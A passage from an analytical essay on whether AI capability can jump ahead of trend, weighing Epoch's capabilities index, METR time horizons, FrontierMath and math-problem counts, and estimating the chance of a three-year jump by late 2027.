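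This is good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, because the test scores curves on their forecasts instead of their fit to past data. It is weaker evidence about when or why progress sped up. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch's own data also cast doubt on the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, it rose by 11 points, not far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The non-reasoning models' average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a fast one, and much of the acceleration may have come before reasoning models. But the evidence for a flat year depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

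METR's series may also show some acceleration because task difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated difficulty directly, without assuming a steady rise, and found that it hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

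The best models crossed this easy stretch around the time of Epoch's estimated break in October 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the unit of measurement, but not all of it, because time horizons kept doubling every few months after models left the easy stretch.

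It is harder to tell whether the pace changed again in 2026. The ECI record rose by 11.5 points from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year, which is nearly double the trend. But it also rose by 10.4 points in the five months to April 2025, and progress then returned to the trend.

### How the measure decides the answer

In 2026, AI was at most a few months ahead of its trend on the two broad measures. The same models show far larger jumps on other measures.

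FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Much of the rise came within a few months. On the revised version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

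Even the size of this rise depends on the measure used. The share of problems solved rose 20-fold, the share unsolved fell 40-fold, and the odds of success rose about 770-fold. The benchmark also has only 14 months of history, so there is no earlier average rate of improvement for converting the rise into years of progress.

Steady progress on the ECI can produce such a rise. Over those 14 months, the best ECI score rose by about 21 points and the log odds on Tier 4 rose by 6.7, which implies a slope of about 0.31 log odds per ECI point. At that slope, a benchmark score goes from 10% to 90% when the ECI rises by 14 points, an ordinary year's gain. The slope is only a rough estimate, because Epoch revised the problems between the first and last scores.

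Counts of solved problems show a much larger jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The old rate was therefore less than one problem a year, so six months brought more than 33 years of progress beyond the trend. An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, solving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years.

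If problems were solved independently at the old rate, the most likely number in six months would be zero. The count therefore reflects a structural break rather than chance. A smooth trend can cause such a break by crossing a threshold, because once a model can solve problems of a certain difficulty, it can try thousands of them cheaply.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe one such case in *On mass-produced math*. In October 2026, OpenAI released a model's results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had been given. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The number of solutions in a given month then depends partly on how many problems someone decides to try.

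Measures closer to everyday work show slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

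These data don't contradict METR's, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months for scientific questions, mathematics contests and software, where answers are easy to check. AI is weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

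Forecasters therefore have to choose a measure before asking whether AI capability will jump. The ECI is the best of these measures for the calculation below because it covers many skills and has a stable recent trend, but combining 41 benchmarks smooths out jumps in any one of them.

### How large improvements in machine learning are

In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla modelled the sizes of individual improvements. They started with speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and found that improvements in world records follow a power law. Their model used data from many games to forecast each one, and it beat a forecast that records would not change. It also beat a simple baseline on machine-learning benchmarks.

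Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements in machine learning are unlikely but can't be ruled out. Their model concerns the size of the next record, so estimating the chance of a large improvement in a given year also requires a forecast of how many records will be set that year. Their work also predates reasoning models.

Research on algorithms suggests that a few inventions matter far more than the rest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looked for the sources of this progress by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. These experiments explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency,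 while the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain.

Most of the rest came from inventions that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain, most of it from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

This supports the view that AI research is lumpy, contrary to what Hanson expected, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump in performance. Suppose an invention's gain in efficiency depends on the amount of computing power, C, as follows:

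gain = (C / C₀)^δ

Here C₀ is the scale at which the invention starts to help, and δ sets how fast its advantage grows. If δ is 0.25 and computing power grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by 41% a year. One invention then raises the drift for as long as computing power keeps growing, without necessarily producing an unusually large gain in any single year. The next invention as important as the transformer could therefore appear in the ECI as a steeper trend.

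### Arguments for and against carrying the fits over

Most records in Farmer and Lafond's sample track unit costs or prices, mainly of chemicals and metals. Factories can only replace equipment gradually, whereas a company can give its users a better AI model within days. Annual averages also hide sudden changes in industrial costs, while the ECI records the best model available on each date. AI might therefore be more prone to jumps than the historical fits imply.

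A more serious objection is that AI may change its own drift. AI already helps with AI research, whereas aluminium doesn't help anyone find cheaper ways to make aluminium. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Globaia notes that this is a subjective estimate about a single company, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

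Doubling the pace for a year would add only one extra year of progress. A jump of N years within a year requires an average pace of N + 1 times the trend, so a ten-year jump would require eleven times the trend. Bottlenecks make such an acceleration difficult. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where faster coding can't substitute for the other parts of research. If coding takes half of researchers' time, then even instant coding could only double their output. The weak results on judgement tasks suggest that such bottlenecks still exist, though better models may remove them.

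A feedback loop could also produce very fast progress without any sudden break. In Epoch's hyperbolic curve, capability is a + b/(t₀ − t), so it grows at a rate of b/(t₀ − t)². Each time the time left until t₀ halves, that rate quadruples. A forecaster who assumed constant drift would see a series of growing jumps, even though the curve is smooth. The data can't yet rule out such curves.

However, the same noise model fits technologies as different as milk and memory chips in Farmer and Lafond's sample. The method can therefore work for AI even if AI differs from those technologies, as long as its drift and volatility stay fairly stable.

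So far, the ECI has been steadier than most technologies in that sample. If it is a random walk, the steps between its records since September 2024 imply a volatility of about 4.6 points a year, or a third of the drift. Volatility is half the drift for transistors and 85% of it for DRAM. Errors in the scores also inflate the ECI figure. But 21 months of data after a known break will look steadier than a longer series that includes the break.

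Large investments may explain some of this steadiness. The leading companies expand their computing power every year, each new model combines many improvements, and a delay at one company matters less if another releases a better model. But OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records, so competition probably explains less of the steadiness than frequent releases do. Large, coordinated investments can also cause a jump, as the nuclear weapons project did.

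The historical fits are therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary deviations in AI progress, which so far amount to months, but a poor guide to changes in the drift itself. AI's short record already contains at least one such change.

### The chance of three extra years of progress

Suppose the question is whether the ECI will make a jump of at least three years of progress in the year to November 2027. The record would have to rise by about 57 points, from 174 to 231, instead of the usual 14. The chances under four assumptions are:

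| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| Gaussian shocks, with the ECI's own volatility since September 2024 | Less than 0.001% |
| Gaussian shocks, with a volatility of 0.8 times the drift | 0.009% |
| Student t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom and the same volatility of 0.8 times the drift | 0.4% |
| A change of pace every four years, with one in ten large enough | 2.5% |

The first row allows for errors in the estimated drift and volatility but assumes the process of the last two years continues. The next two rows use the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's line predicts for a technology that improves as fast as transistors. The heavy tail then raises the chance about 40-fold, but no AI series is long enough to show whether such a tail exists.

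The last row counts the 2024 acceleration as one break in just under four years of data. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. The 95% range runs from a break every eight months to one every 150 years, which would put the chance of the jump anywhere from 0.07% to 14%. The share of one in ten is a guess. The 2024 break roughly doubled the pace, while this jump would require four times the current pace from the first day of the year. If the acceleration came halfway through the year, progress would have to run at seven times the current pace for the remaining six months.

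The index might also fail to measure a jump this large. Benchmarks can't distinguish between models that all score near 100%, so Epoch would need much harder tests to separate an index score of 231 from, say, 200.

The two lowest figures are too low, because they rule out another change of pace even though the series recently had one. A chance between 0.4% and about 3% seems reasonable for someone who expects research bottlenecks to persist. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will quadruple the pace of research by the start of that year, and keep it there, should put the chance of the jump at about 10%. None of the historical fits can disprove that estimate.
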